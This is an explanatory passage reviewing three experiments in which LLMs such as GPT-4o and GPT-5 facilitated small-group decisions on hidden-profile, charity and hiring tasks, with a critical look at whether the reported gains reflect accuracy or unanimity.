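Two large experiments with neutral AI facilitators suggest that getting people to talk more, or to enjoy the discussion more, isn't enough to improve the outcome. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,475 people in 281 groups a hidden-profile task about choosing a city for a sporting event. Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned about three more facts on average than groups with no facilitator, but only 23% of them chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without one, though that difference could be due to chance. If they had simply added up the good and bad facts they mentioned, 63% would have chosen it. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) had 879 people divide real money among charities. AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement.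 People preferred it and often said that it included everyone, but participation was no more equal. It also reduced one charity's share by up to 5.5 percentage points, perhaps because the AI repeated some members' unusual proposals and made them seem more reasonable.

### A facilitator that sometimes objects

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a facilitator that could also play devil's advocate. Their 138 groups of three strangers chose among three candidates for a university job. Each candidate had ten ratings, but each group member could see only six of them. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings.

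The facilitator, GPT-5, followed the chat without seeing the ratings or knowing which candidate was best. After each message, it scored three possible responses from 0 to 100 for helpfulness: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member to contribute, or presenting an alternative if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It sent the highest-scoring response only if the score was above 70. In some groups everyone saw its messages, and in others each member had a private facilitator. All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of groups without AI and in 56.5% of groups with either kind of facilitator (p = 0.009 for the two kinds combined).

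The gain is large, on a question with a right answer, and the model was much newer than Chiang's or Lee's. Nobody knows how much of the gain is due to the devil's advocate, because every facilitator could use all three responses. The groups also hadn't asked for opposition.

Some of the gain may reflect agreement more than accuracy. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a group with two right votes and one wrong one counted as a failure. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high in groups with the facilitator. Suppose that half of the groups without AI were unanimous. The groups with AI would then have been unanimous a little over 80% of the time, and the share of unanimous groups that were right would have risen only from 65% to about 69%. In that case, much of the facilitator's success would have come from getting the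 last member to agree with two who were already right. That is useful, but the system was meant partly to stop groups from agreeing too soon.

The starting positions may also explain why this facilitator succeeded when Alsobay's didn't. In the sporting-event task, every member's facts favoured the same wrong city. In the hiring task, each member's facts favoured a different candidate, so every group had reason to disagree from the start, and one member had reason to support the best candidate. Schulz-Hardt's groups also did better when their members began by disagreeing. Córdova and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with groups whose members all start out favouring the same wrong candidate. Those groups would need a devil's advocate most, since no member would have a reason to object.
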